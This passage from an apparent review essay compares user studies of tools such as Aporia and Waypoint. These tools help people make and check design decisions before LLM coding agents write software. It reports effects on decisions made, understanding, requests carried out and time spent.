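*DynEx* (Ma, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to program prototypes. People work through a structured "Design Matrix" of possible designs before the LLM writes any code, then test and approve the code one step at a time. In a study with ten experts, DynEx increased exploration and led to more complex prototypes, though complexity isn't necessarily an improvement, particularly in software that somebody has to maintain.

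Designers may also want to change one step in an LLM's reasoning without losing the rest. In *DesignerlyLoop*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the designer's intentions and the LLM's reasoning on separate layers of a diagram, so designers can inspect the reasoning and regenerate only the part they disagree with. The researchers had earlier watched designers spend 40% to 60% of their sessions asking a chat assistant follow-up questions to work out how it had reached its answers. In a study with 20 designers, the diagram improved the quality and creativity of their designs, though they were not designing software.

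### Aporia: one decision at a time

Aporia, the tool described in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, asks people to make decisions instead of showing them more designs. In the paper's example, a programmer is building a website for reviewing conference papers. Any logged-in user can see everything about every paper, and he wants to restrict that access.

He types in this goal, and Aporia shows him a set of yes-or-no questions, including whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. When he opens that question, he sees arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. He answers yes. The question also reminds him that he wants double-blind reviewing, in which reviewers don't know who the authors are either, so he adds this as a comment. The decision appears in a list called the Decision Bank, where he can edit or withdraw it. Later he adds a decision Aporia hadn't asked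 about, that administrators can always see everything.

Aporia turns each decision into a set of tests. For double-blind reviewing, one test might open a paper's page as one of its authors and check that the reviewers' names are missing, and another might open it as a reviewer and check that the authors' names are missing. Each test has a short summary in plain English. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, a coding agent writes the feature and runs the tests.

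In the researchers' hypothetical scenario, an ordinary agent would have given the programmer a long plan that included a sentence about hiding reviewers' identities from authors. They suggest that he might have accepted it without noticing that this was only single-blind reviewing, or that there was a choice to make. With Aporia, the outcome still depends on the programmer, because a plain "yes" to its question would also have given him single-blind reviewing.

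In the study, 14 people, six of them professional engineers, each added one feature to the same website with Aporia and another with the agent Claude Code. Both tools used the same LLM, and each task lasted 25 minutes. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in answer to a question.

These counts measure engagement, and they give an advantage to a tool that works by asking questions. Each "yes" counted as a decision, though one participant admitted to sometimes "just kind of clicking yes". The researchers also had to divide people's messages to Claude Code into comparable decisions by hand, which they acknowledge was partly subjective.

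The evidence on understanding is stronger. After each task, participants described from memory the rules their program followed, such as which users could see which details of a paper. The researchers then compared these descriptions with the code. On average, 4.7% of the described rules were wrong with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. People described about 11 rules each, so they made about one mistake every two sessions with Aporia and a little more than one per session with Claude Code. Seven people began to doubt their design when they had to describe it after using Claude Code, and none did after using Aporia.

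Aporia asks five questions at a time because people in early trials were overwhelmed by more and left idle by fewer. Participants reported no more mental effort with Aporia than with Claude Code. But 11 of the 14 said they did not always look closely at the tests from either tool, and they found some of the questions irrelevant or obvious. Three had trouble changing direction partway through.

Questions can also influence the answers. One participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because Aporia showed that the existing code already had one. Following the existing code may still have been sensible. Aporia also handles only decisions that a test can check. It can ask who may see a review, but it is poorly suited to choosing between a single program and many small functions, since both could pass the same tests.

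### Waypoint: revising the agent's plan

Felder and colleagues' tool, Waypoint, starts from a complete plan written by a coding agent. The plan lists the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, its main decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and the checks that each stage must pass. A developer can comment on any part, edit the text, reject an assumption or add a check. The agent then revises the plan and starts coding only when the developer accepts it. Details that only the agent needs stay hidden unless the developer opens them.

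Sixteen people, most of them developers, each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager, one for restoring deleted bookmarks and one for arranging bookmarks in a custom order. Each person used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other.

Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The number of revision rounds was the same, 21 in total with each method. Participants used the extra time to raise more points, 83 against 54:

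| What the point was about | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software must do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| How the plan was written or organised | 7 | 12 |

The table leaves out smaller categories, such as requests for clarification. People questioned how the agent planned to build the feature about as often with Waypoint as without it, even though Waypoint showed them rejected alternatives. The agent's first proposal is most likely to anchor people on these implementation choices. Waypoint seems to have made people more thorough about requirements and testing, but there is no sign that it led them to consider more designs.

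Waypoint did help get participants' requests carried out. After the sessions, agents carried out all the accepted plans without supervision. With Waypoint, they followed 31 of the 33 requests that the researchers could trace, compared with 11 of 18 without it. Most of the requests they missed without Waypoint concerned tests or other checks, but one concerned the structure of the program. A participant had asked for a shared layer of code so that the agent wouldn't have to change 83 places separately. The agent created the layer, used it in one place, and changed the rest individually.

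Participants felt more in control with Waypoint (4.1 against 3.3 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to let the agent work without further changes (3.9 against 3.4), but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the codebase. Becoming more willing to let the agent work without understanding more could lead to over-reliance, though it may have been justified here because the agents followed more of what people had asked for.

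### Did the designs get better?

Most of these studies measured how people worked with a tool, not whether they ended up with a better design.

| Tool | People | Findings about the work | Findings about the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pail | 11 | None | All found a new alternative, and nearly all complained of overload |
| HAICo | 24 | More novel and varied images | Higher ratings for creative support and ease of use |
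| DynEx | 10 | More complex prototypes | More exploration |
| DesignerlyLoop | 20 | Better and more creative designs | More reflection on their own intentions |
| Aporia | 14 | None on quality | More decisions, and fewer mistakes in describing the program |
| Waypoint | 16 | More requests carried out, but no difference in test results | More control, longer reviews and the same quiz scores |

The clearest improvements in the work itself come from HAICo and DesignerlyLoop, neither of which tested software design. Felder and colleagues came closest to measuring software quality, but their tests were too easy to separate good results from poor ones. All 32 implementations passed, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. One program passed without its planned web and mobile parts because the tests covered only the server side.

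Designs made with Aporia would be hard to rank because the tasks deliberately left choices open. For example, some conferences want double-blind reviewing and others don't. But researchers could ask conference organisers to judge the finished policies without knowing which tool produced them. Until then, a higher number of decisions shows only that people decided more for themselves.

### Reading more or deciding more

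Showing more options makes anchoring less likely, but each option takes time to read. Suppose designing the bicycle app involves 12 decisions with three alternatives each. The designers could manage to read all 36 alternatives if nothing changed while they read, but in Pail a single choice could change much of what was on the screen. They also couldn't compare every complete design, because the alternatives can be combined in 531,441 ways.

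Asking designers one question at a time gives them less to read and keeps them making decisions, so it mainly guards against over-reliance. It does much less to reduce anchoring, because the LLM chooses the questions. Designers could answer all 12 carefully and never wonder whether the app should have a different purpose. They also work more slowly this way, as Waypoint's longer reviews show. Running the accepted plans also took longer with Waypoint (21.7 minutes against 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 against $3.29), though the agents wrote more than twice as many tests.

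This effort makes sense where a mistake would be hard to undo. Two designers could compare three data models, because later work depends on their choice, but settle who may delete a review with a single question and let the LLM choose the colours. Participants in both studies said something similar. Those who tried Aporia wanted its questions for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small changes. One of Waypoint's users would choose it for a new feature and the faster plan mode for a small bug fix.
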